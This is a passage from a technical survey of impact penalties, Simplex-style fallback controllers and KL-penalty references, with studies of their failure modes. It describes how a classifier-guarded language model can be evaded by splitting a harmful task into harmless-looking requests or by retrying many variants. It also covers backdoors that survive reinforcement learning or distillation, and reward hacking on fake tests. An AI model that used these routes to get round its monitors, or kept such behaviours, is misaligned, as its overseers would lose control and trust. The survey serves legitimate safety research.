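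Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The baseline and whether gains are penalized may therefore matter more than whether the penalty is based on states or random rewards. Each test isolates one known failure, and none includes a case like the open door, where the agent should undo something.

None of these measures separates good changes from bad ones unless designers specify what they value. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The penalty favours a reaction that releases a small mass of toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight, lambda, does not correct this.

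### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) instead reward the agent for keeping future tasks possible. Each task is to reach a randomly chosen state. The agent earns γ^N if it could reach that state in N steps, averaged over possible tasks. Breaking a vase makes every task that needs the vase impossible, which lowers the reward without anyone having to list vases as valuable.

Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. If a customer eats the sushi, tasks involving sushi become impossible, so the agent takes the dish away. In a two-state example, the agent can interfere to keep the world in its first state, from which both states are reachable, or let it move permanently to the second. With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the task of reaching the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching the first.

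The repair is to compare the agent with a second, imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. Each then tries the same future task, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have finished. If the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs M, the reward is

γ^max(N, M).

The larger number is at least M, so no policy can earn more than γ^M, which the baseline policy earns. The reward therefore gives no incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment. In such an environment, it also gives the same incentives as relative reachability, with a clearer justification.

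In the experiments, the agent had to avoid interfering with sushi, breaking a vase and putting boxes where it couldn't recover them. The table gives the average number of these errors per episode for agents that calculated future rewards exactly.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
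| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method in the second row fails on the box tasks because they require irreversible actions. Once the agent can no longer return to the start, it has no more reward to lose.

A version that estimated the rewards with a small neural network was less reliable. With the baseline, it interfered in Sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 times without the baseline, but it still averaged 0.53 side effects with two boxes. With three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, it averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

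### A larger test in SafeLife

Grid worlds like these have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent creates or removes certain cells for reward while trying not to disturb patterns of green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in such large, changing environments.

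In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. They had an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress each view of the game to one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The penalty compared each action with doing nothing for one step. They scored side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the world had evolved undisturbed, so the score itself used the ordinary inaction baseline.

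| Task | AUP's task reward compared with ordinary training | AUP's side effects as a share of ordinary training's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduced side effects in every task, sometimes with no loss of reward. In two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, a simple penalty on differences from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. A starting-state baseline can therefore look good in a static test but fail when the environment changes for reasons other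 than the agent's actions.

These results are limited in generality because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in their training environments, and performance depended on which environments the generator produced. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one. They also suspect that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards but not why a random goal should help.

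### Why sensitive environments lead to inaction

With a larger lambda, the SafeLife agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. Lowering lambda may not fix this because, as with an occupancy penalty, there may be no useful value.

Suppose every action sets off many harmless changes that add 10 to the deviation. A careful action earns 1. A harmful shortcut earns 1.2 and raises the deviation to 11. Doing nothing earns 0. The careful action beats inaction only if lambda is below 0.1, and it beats the shortcut only if lambda is above 0.2. So at any lambda, the agent does nothing or takes the shortcut. Without the harmless changes, any lambda above 0.2 would work.

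Lindner and colleagues argue that this is likely in chaotic environments, where even moving around changes the weather in the long run. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it can predict more of the harmless consequences and is penalized for all of them. Sensitivity matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have large effects, since the agent can avoid those and still do its job.

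Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world more coarsely. Their penalty would track millions or even billions of broad variables, such as air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and ignore the positions of individual atoms. A powerful agent could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these variables. But small actions can still change them. In one of their examples, an AI system decides a very close election by giving an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits that morning.

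They think such an effect should count as low impact because nobody could have predicted it, so they compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes. For each combination of the variables, they take the difference between its probability with the AI system on and its probability with the system off. The penalty is the largest of these differences. If breakfast is as likely to help one candidate as the other, the penalty is small. KL divergence wouldn't work over complete descriptions of the world, because one distribution gives zero probability to the system being on and the other gives zero probability to it being off.

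Averages can hide interference, though. Suppose a visitor would knock over a vase 10% of the time. An agent that stopped the visitor and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prefer to compare two worlds with the same chance events, so that the visitor knocks over the vase in both or in neither. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

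Starting with a high lambda and lowering it until the agent does something useful is also risky. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction could take the agent from inaction straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, because the mere news that a powerful AI system had acted could affect policy and research for years. They suggest exempting the intended output, such as a message, from the penalty. This allows the message to have a large effect while penalising other forms of influence, but it doesn't make the message safe.

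### Tests since 2025

#### A penalty that discourages rescue

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests AUP in grid worlds where causing damage is the right choice. The grid worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal and has no instructions to protect vats or rescue people. The AUP penalty uses the stepwise baseline and counts only losses.

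When an empty vat stood on the shortest route, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. When a person was trapped in the vat, an agent without the penalty freed them in 99% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the agent freed them in 0.3% of episodes. Leaving the person in the vat incurs no penalty because the reference policy does the same.

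Tong and colleagues then added a reward for actions that improve the other person's situation, which they estimated by applying the agent's own auxiliary goals from the person's position. A person stuck in a vat can't achieve much under any goal, so freeing them counted as a large improvement. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still nearly always spared the vat when the only one on its route was empty. An impact penalty alone can't supply this concern for other people, whichever inaction baseline it uses.

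#### Language-model agents

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents or adding guards outside the model. One such guard blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP into a guard. A main model scores several possible actions for usefulness. Weaker models, called overseers, score the same actions and a conservative baseline action. An action's penalty is the absolute difference between its score and the baseline action's score, summed over the overseers. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness score minus lambda times the penalty.

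This is a stepwise comparison that uses overseers' judgements instead of simulated states. It uses no rollouts, so it detects delayed harm only if the overseers anticipate it.

The method also sets lambda automatically. Designers choose a target rate of violations, alpha. After each action, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adds

step size × (loss − alpha)

to lambda, so a violation makes the agent more cautious and a safe action makes it slightly less so. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

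average loss = alpha + (final lambda − initial lambda) / (step size × T).

Lambda can't keep rising, because above some value the agent always takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, and the average loss ends up no higher than alpha. The proof requires every other action to have a penalty above zero. If the overseers give a harmful action the same score as the baseline action, no value of lambda will block it.

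Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged matters such as harm and honesty. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

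| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. The 5% target was harder to meet in so few steps. With a step size of 0.1, each 0.1 that lambda finishes above its starting value adds one percentage point to the violation rate over 100 steps. In a separate coding test, the method also kept a deliberately misbehaving agent close to its targets, though the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without the penalty.

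The guarantee depends on knowing the loss after each action. In the game, calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 both detected violations and determined the baseline action, so a missed violation would affect neither the penalty weight nor the reported rate. The target is also an average over time. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because lambda rises only after a violation.

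## Building a fallback controller and its switching rule

Overman and Bayati's guard becomes more cautious only after a violation. A fallback controller has to act before the first violation, so its designers need to know in advance which states it can still recover from. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, is the standard way to combine an advanced controller, a fallback and a decision module.

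### Where the design came from

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

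Simplex allows different controllers to disagree and judges them by the state of the plant. Taking a majority vote among three copies of the software handles upgrades poorly. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it. If they upgrade two, the new version controls the plant even if it has a bug. In one demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted bugs. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

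Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described Simplex in a 1998 conference paper, and Sha stated the general principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a slow sorting program that engineers have verified and a fast one they haven't. The fast program is allowed to rearrange a list but not to add, remove or change items, and a simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

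Controllers often can't work this way because it may be impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the system from there, the command can go ahead even if it's a mistake.

The Boeing 777 has a normal controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

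### The recoverable set and the safety argument

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of safe states such that, if the system starts in the set and the fallback acts for one decision cycle, the system is still in the set afterwards.

In each cycle, the decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's proposed action would produce. It allows the action if that state is in the recoverable set and otherwise gives control to the fallback. The safety proof is an induction over cycles:

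1. The system starts in the recoverable set.
2. Suppose it is in the set at the start of some cycle. If the module allows the proposed action, the system is still in the set at the end, because that is what the module checked.
3. If the module rejects the action, the fallback acts, and by definition this also keeps the system in the set.
4. The system is therefore in the set at the start of every cycle, and no state in the set is unsafe.

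The module also has to check that the system doesn't pass through an unsafe state during the cycle.

The proof holds for any advanced controller, but only if the recoverable set is correct, the module has the correct current state and predicts accurately, and both the module and the fallback keep working. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the design allows for.

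### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/10 = 40 m, so the state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 40 m away.

Switching at 40 m would be too late, however, because the advanced controller's last action applies for a whole cycle before the fallback can start braking. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 s and the vehicle can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In that time:

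- the vehicle travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m;
- its speed rises to 20.3 m/s, which increases the stopping distance to 20.3²/10 ≈ 41.2 m.

The module therefore has to switch at about 43.2 m. With a one-second cycle, the vehicle could travel 21.5 m and reach 23 m/s, so the threshold would be 74.4 m.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to build the rule. The simplest is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change that any action could cause in one cycle. For the vehicle, this gives a threshold of 43.2 m whatever the advanced controller proposes. The module can instead simulate the proposed action. If the vehicle will only coast, a threshold of 42 m is enough, so the advanced controller can run for longer. If the system's behaviour is uncertain, the module can compute every state that might result and switch if any is outside the recoverable set.

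### Deriving the rule from a barrier certificate

Most systems' recoverable sets, unlike the vehicle's, have no simple formula. A barrier certificate identifies a usable part of the set. It is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the fallback is in control. Every state where h is positive is therefore recoverable, though others may be too.

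For the vehicle, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus v²/10. Under full braking, both terms fall at the same rate, so h stays constant and the vehicle stops with h metres to spare.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from h. The rule uses a Taylor expansion to estimate h one cycle ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. It also takes over if any variable might leave its operating limits during the cycle, because the error bound is valid only within those limits.

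When the vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s², h falls by about 3.2 m in one cycle, and the error in that estimate is at most 0.024 m. The rule therefore requires a margin of about 3.2 m on top of the 40 m stopping distance, which gives the same threshold as before.

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network). A neural network had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target, with a conventional voltage controller as the fallback. Each cycle lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

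To test whether the rule switched too early, they replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after an average of 127.4 cycles. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 cycles, so the rule switched only about 9 milliseconds before a violation.

The neural network seemed reliable. In the simplest of three configurations, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback, and it never triggered a switch in 100 ordinary runs. But Damare and colleagues also searched for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail. Starting from 100,000 states, they found between five and eight such cases per configuration, few enough that ordinary testing could easily have missed them. All of these cases led to a violation when the network ran alone,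 but none did with the fallback in place.

### Checking an escape plan at run time

Verifying a fallback in advance can be impractical for a fast system with complicated physics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines.) Each cycle has four steps:

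1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback produces a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, the plan might be to accelerate for one cycle, brake to a halt and stay there.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
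4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

The induction now applies to plans instead of states. The module starts with a safe plan. After the module carries out one step, the rest of the plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. The fallback can therefore make mistakes without endangering the system.

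A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would make the advanced controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second property, transparency, which means that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

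Tests of the design used simulated F-16s that started around the edge of a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were unreliable here because their designers had mainly considered encounters between two aircraft. The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet.

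| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks' larger separation with four aircraft came from turning the aircraft much further off course than necessary, so it isn't an advantage. Black-Box Simplex intervened just enough to maintain the required distance.

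The module checked each aircraft plan with a single simulation, so the guarantee doesn't cover wind gusts or model errors. A more cautious module would compute the full range of possible outcomes. That computation took only about two milliseconds for seven simulated robots with simple dynamics, but it would be much harder for fifteen aircraft, which together have 240 state variables.

Even ordinary simulation could be a bottleneck. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating fifteen one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. With a decision due every two seconds, the simulation of a long plan might not finish in time. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans, but those plans would override the advanced controller more often.

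A verified fallback is the better choice if engineers can find its recoverable set in advance. Run-time checks suit more complicated fallbacks, but they need a fast, accurate simulator and a state in which the system can wait safely. A car can wait by stopping, but the F-16s had to keep moving, so their initial safe plan was to fly in circles that didn't intersect.

### Switching back and retraining

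In the original Simplex design, a failed advanced controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. Many later versions return control to it automatically. This doesn't weaken the safety proof, because the decision module still checks the next action, but control may pass back and forth between the two controllers too often. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) warn that such switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

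The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control to the advanced controller stricter than the condition for letting it stay in control. Phan and colleagues tested this on a small simulated rover. When the rover is at top speed, the fallback takes over if the next action would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. For other systems, they simulated the advanced controller several steps ahead and returned control only if it wouldn't trigger another switch.

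They also retrained the neural controller while the fallback was driving the rover. At each step, the neural controller proposed an action and a simulation computed the result, but the rover carried out only the fallback's action. The neural controller received a large penalty for any unrecoverable action.

The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller from 1,000 starting points without the fallback.

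| Outcome of the run | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than retraining, perhaps because retraining concentrated on the situations in which the controller had failed. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the retrained controller still failed in eight runs, so the rover needs the fallback even after retraining, though less often.

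Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't remove insulin after an overdose, so their fallback can only turn off the pump. They defined the recoverable set as the states from which blood glucose wouldn't fall dangerously low with the pump off.

They deliberately undertrained the neural controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs, then in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none. This recoverable set covers only low blood glucose, though, and leaving the pump off for too long would cause a different kind of harm.

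### Shields that replace single actions

A shield blocks or changes one unsafe action and lets the learned controller choose the next. Suppose the vehicle is 42.5 m from the obstacle and the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s². A full switch would apply the brakes, but a shield could reduce the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. Shielding is less disruptive than switching, but designers still need a recoverable set to know which actions to allow.

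Shields can also protect equipment during training, although a learner may then never find out which actions were unsafe. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated pendulum. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action with a different one, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner received a penalty for its unrecoverable action, and the fallback safely ended the run.

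They then tested the policies without a shield from 1,000 starting points. The policies trained on replacement actions took an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties took none in 500 steps. The results were similar for two learning algorithms, and replacing the unsafe actions with random safe ones didn't help. Designers who train a controller behind a shield should therefore include the blocked actions in its training and penalize them.

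Damare and colleagues kept a penalty for blocked actions when they retrained their microgrid controller. They found that, with this penalty, learning from the fallback's actions worked about as well as learning from simulations of the controller's own proposals. The penalty may therefore matter more than the source of the other training examples.

### How much a cautious threshold costs

The microgrid rule switched at almost the last moment, but Jäger and colleagues had to be much more cautious with a delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. The advanced controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback drove at up to 0.5 m/s and steered towards a point 1 m ahead on the path.

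They estimated the recoverable set from 1,190,700 simulations of the fallback, covering 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In the region where the fallback always recovered, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from the path. They reduced this limit by 0.05 m, the furthest the robot can travel in one cycle. After each switch, the fallback stayed in control for 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations.

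They then ran each controller 30 times on a simulated square course with sharp corners. They also tested a version of the neural network whose training they had stopped early.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Neural network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Neural network with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Poorly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
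| Poorly trained network with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The fallback kept even the poorly trained network within 1 m of the path. But the combined systems were hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path, so the neural network brought almost no benefit on this course. On a gently curving course, where the fallback was rarely needed, the fully trained network with the fallback averaged 0.543 m/s, against 0.498 m/s for the fallback alone. The fallback may already be good enough by itself, so it makes sense to test it alone before adopting this design.

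The table also shows an error in the recoverable set. The robot should never have strayed more than 0.681 m, but it did with both networks. Jäger and colleagues attribute the largest deviation to the sharp corners, which created situations that their simulations of the fallback hadn't covered. The robot stayed within 1 m only because the safety limit left some room for error.

### Auto GCAS in service

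The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, shows that the approach works outside simulations. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in late 2014. Hobbs and colleagues report that, before the rescue, the pilot's instructor ordered him by radio to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, and an automatic cockpit voice warned him at about 11,000 and 8,000 feet.

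The pilot couldn't respond, so none of this helped. A design that only alerts a human operator would have failed here. Auto GCAS could take control without the pilot's cooperation, and its manoeuvre was simple enough to plan in advance.

Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless regard run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

### Isolating the fallback from learned components

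A neural network can also interfere with the fallback through the computer they share, for example by using too much processing time or giving an attacker a way in. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running two virtual machines on one computer. One contains the neural network, and the other contains the fallback and the decision module and controls the motors. If the network's output is late, the fallback takes over.

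The first test of the design used a physical pendulum. The decision module computed an instability index, which was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control once it fell below 0.1.

However, the module checked the current state instead of predicting the next one to save computing time, which is the same mistake as switching at 40 m in the braking example. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require the prediction. They left it out because their estimate of the recoverable set was probably much smaller than the true set, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. The induction proof no longer applies without the prediction, though leaving it out may be reasonable for a laboratory pendulum.

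Their second system was a rover in a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety stop began within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover where necessary, and it finished the course.

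The neural network could use a camera, but the decision module relied only on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so the safety check did not depend on learned perception. This separation is harder to achieve in systems that need machine learning to recognise their surroundings, such as a car that has to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Adding 1 m to the braking threshold covers a known sensor error of up to 1 m, but no margin helps if the perception system misses the pedestrian entirely.

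In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. They distinguish a model's capability from its authority. The model can propose any action but can affect the physical world only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold. They accept that some conditions depend on hidden states or future behaviour, or take too long to check, and that thresholds chosen from test results don't provide formal guarantees.

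### Fallbacks for language models

A company that provides a language model can use a similar arrangement. A classifier, a model trained to recognise certain kinds of content, checks each request or draft response. If it flags a problem, the system refuses or passes the request to a weaker or older model. The newest model is the advanced controller, the classifier is the decision module, and the refusal or the other model is the fallback.

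Some of the Simplex approach carries over. The fallback can be much less capable than the main model, and the company can run the classifier where the main model can't alter it. A weaker model may also be less able to help with a dangerous task, such as making a weapon. An older model has a track record, rather like the 747's control laws. But engineers could work out which flight conditions those laws could handle, and nobody can do the same for all the conversations an older model might have.

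The most important missing part is the recoverable set, meaning the conversations that the fallback could still keep safe. Designers can't compute this set because no equations predict what a user will do with an answer. The classifier estimates whether a text looks dangerous, not whether the fallback could still prevent harm afterwards.

The second step of the induction therefore fails. A user might collect nine harmless-looking answers from the main model before the classifier flags the tenth request. Sending that request to an older model doesn't take back the first nine answers, and most of the dangerous work may already be done.

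The chance that the classifier misses a harmful request also grows with repeated attempts. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful requests and someone tries 100 versions of the same request. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the braking example, repeated attempts to accelerate don't weaken the check. The Simplex proof also holds whatever the advanced controller does, whereas a company that replaces its main model can't assume its classifier will work equally well, because the new model may produce harmful content that the classifier wasn't trained on.

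Some tasks are more like Sha's sorting example because a simple program can check the output. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach for formal proofs and program translation, where a model proposes an answer and an independent checker accepts or rejects it. This guarantees only the properties that the checker tests.

For agents that use software tools, backups can partly substitute for the recoverable set. Designers could treat a state as recoverable if a tested backup can restore it, and require human approval for actions that a backup can't undo, such as sending emails or making payments. In a version of Black-Box Simplex, the agent would submit a plan for undoing each action, and the system would test the action and the plan on a copy before allowing the action on the original. This would protect the files and databases included in the copy, but it couldn't recall information the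 agent had already sent.

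## Checking that the reference is itself safe

A fallback controller can take over in time and still do harm if its response is wrong for the situation. The references used in the other two methods can also be unsafe. A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its base model, including the base model's faults, and an impact penalty may compare the agent with a baseline in which something terrible happens. Engineers therefore need to test the reference by itself before relying on it.

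### What a KL penalty keeps from the base model

At the optimum of KL-penalized training, two responses with equal rewards have the same relative odds as in the base model. So if the reward model scores a flawed response the same as a sound one, training doesn't make the flawed response rarer relative to the sound one.

If the reward model does give flawed answers lower scores, the result depends on beta. Suppose the base model gives a biased answer half the time, and the biased answer scores 1 point less than the unbiased one.

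| Beta | Probability of the biased answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 38% |

A larger beta protects more against errors in the reward, but it also preserves more of any flaw in the base model. Designers who raise beta because they distrust the reward model are therefore relying more on the base model.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) discusses the case where the trained policy still prefers the worse response. The formula for the optimum implies that this happens when the base model's log-odds in favour of that response exceed the reward difference divided by beta. In the example with a beta of 1, a base model that gave the biased answer more than 73% of the time would still favour it after training. The paper treats this as correct optimisation of the stated objective, which developers can change by adjusting beta or improving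 the reward model. DPO and its relatives have the same limitation.

A biased reference also distorts choices where neither answer is wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With a beta of 1 and a reference that gives both equally often, the optimal policy gives A 60% of the time. If the reference gives A only 10% of the time, that falls to 14%. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), early stopping reduces this bias but can't eliminate it, and replacing KL with another divergence doesn't eliminate it either. The paper's alternative objective provably reproduces the reward model's preferences, so it would also reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

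### Backdoors and other inherited flaws

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the reward never penalises the behaviour. A KL penalty doesn't help, because the frozen base model has the same backdoor.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) tested whether backdoors in coding agents survive reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Planting the backdoor had made the models worse at ordinary programming, and a short period of training reversed this. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 103 to 137. The attack's success rate hardly changed. This is evidence about reinforcement learning in general and does not measure what a KL penalty adds, but it shows that better performance on clean tasks does not mean a flaw is gone.

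A KL objective can also pass a backdoor from one model to another. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to describe images by matching the output probabilities of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model. This training is like using a KL penalty with no reward. When the training text came from the larger model, the forward KL transferred the backdoor more strongly than the reverse KL. The reverse KL still transferred it effectively when the text came from the smaller model and 10% of the data was poisoned.

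The base model can influence the reward too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that training on human feedback can reinforce a model's misaligned biases, because developers build the preference data from the model's own outputs. Suppose the model's best-written answers also tend to promote one company's products. Labellers who choose the better writing would then teach the reward model to favour the promotion. The reward and the reference would share this flaw, so neither would correct the other.

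### What a safer reference can do

If the reference policy does not cheat, even a weak penalty can be effective. In the coding experiment with fake tests, where the base model never cheated, Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of their default-prompt penalty from 0.01 to 1. Even at the lowest weight, hacking stayed at or below 0.7%, compared with about 50% without a penalty. More hacking remained when the prompt encouraged it. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

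The trade-off can be much worse when the training data carries the flaw. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies models that pick up unwanted traits from another model's outputs. One experiment compared KL penalties of different strengths with "corridor regularisation", which penalises a measure of the unwanted trait only when that measure leaves a band around the base model's value.

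| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor regularisation | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The corridor method removed most of the misalignment without reducing accuracy, but designers have to know which trait to monitor. It also returns the trait to the base model's level, which is only useful if that level is acceptable.

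Developers can sometimes choose a different reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked this choice because nearly everyone uses the initial fine-tuned model by default. As its title suggests, the paper favours aligning a model before distilling it into a smaller one. Developers can test whether the choice matters by running the same short training twice, changing only the reference, and comparing the harmful behaviour that remains.

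A policy close to a safe reference can still be unsafe. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several aligned models on school maths and found that their safety scores fell as they moved further from where they started. Testing only the frozen starting model would miss this decline. Most training settings kept the divergence below 0.3 nats per token, but that still allows up to 60 nats over a 200-token answer.

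### When doing nothing causes the crash

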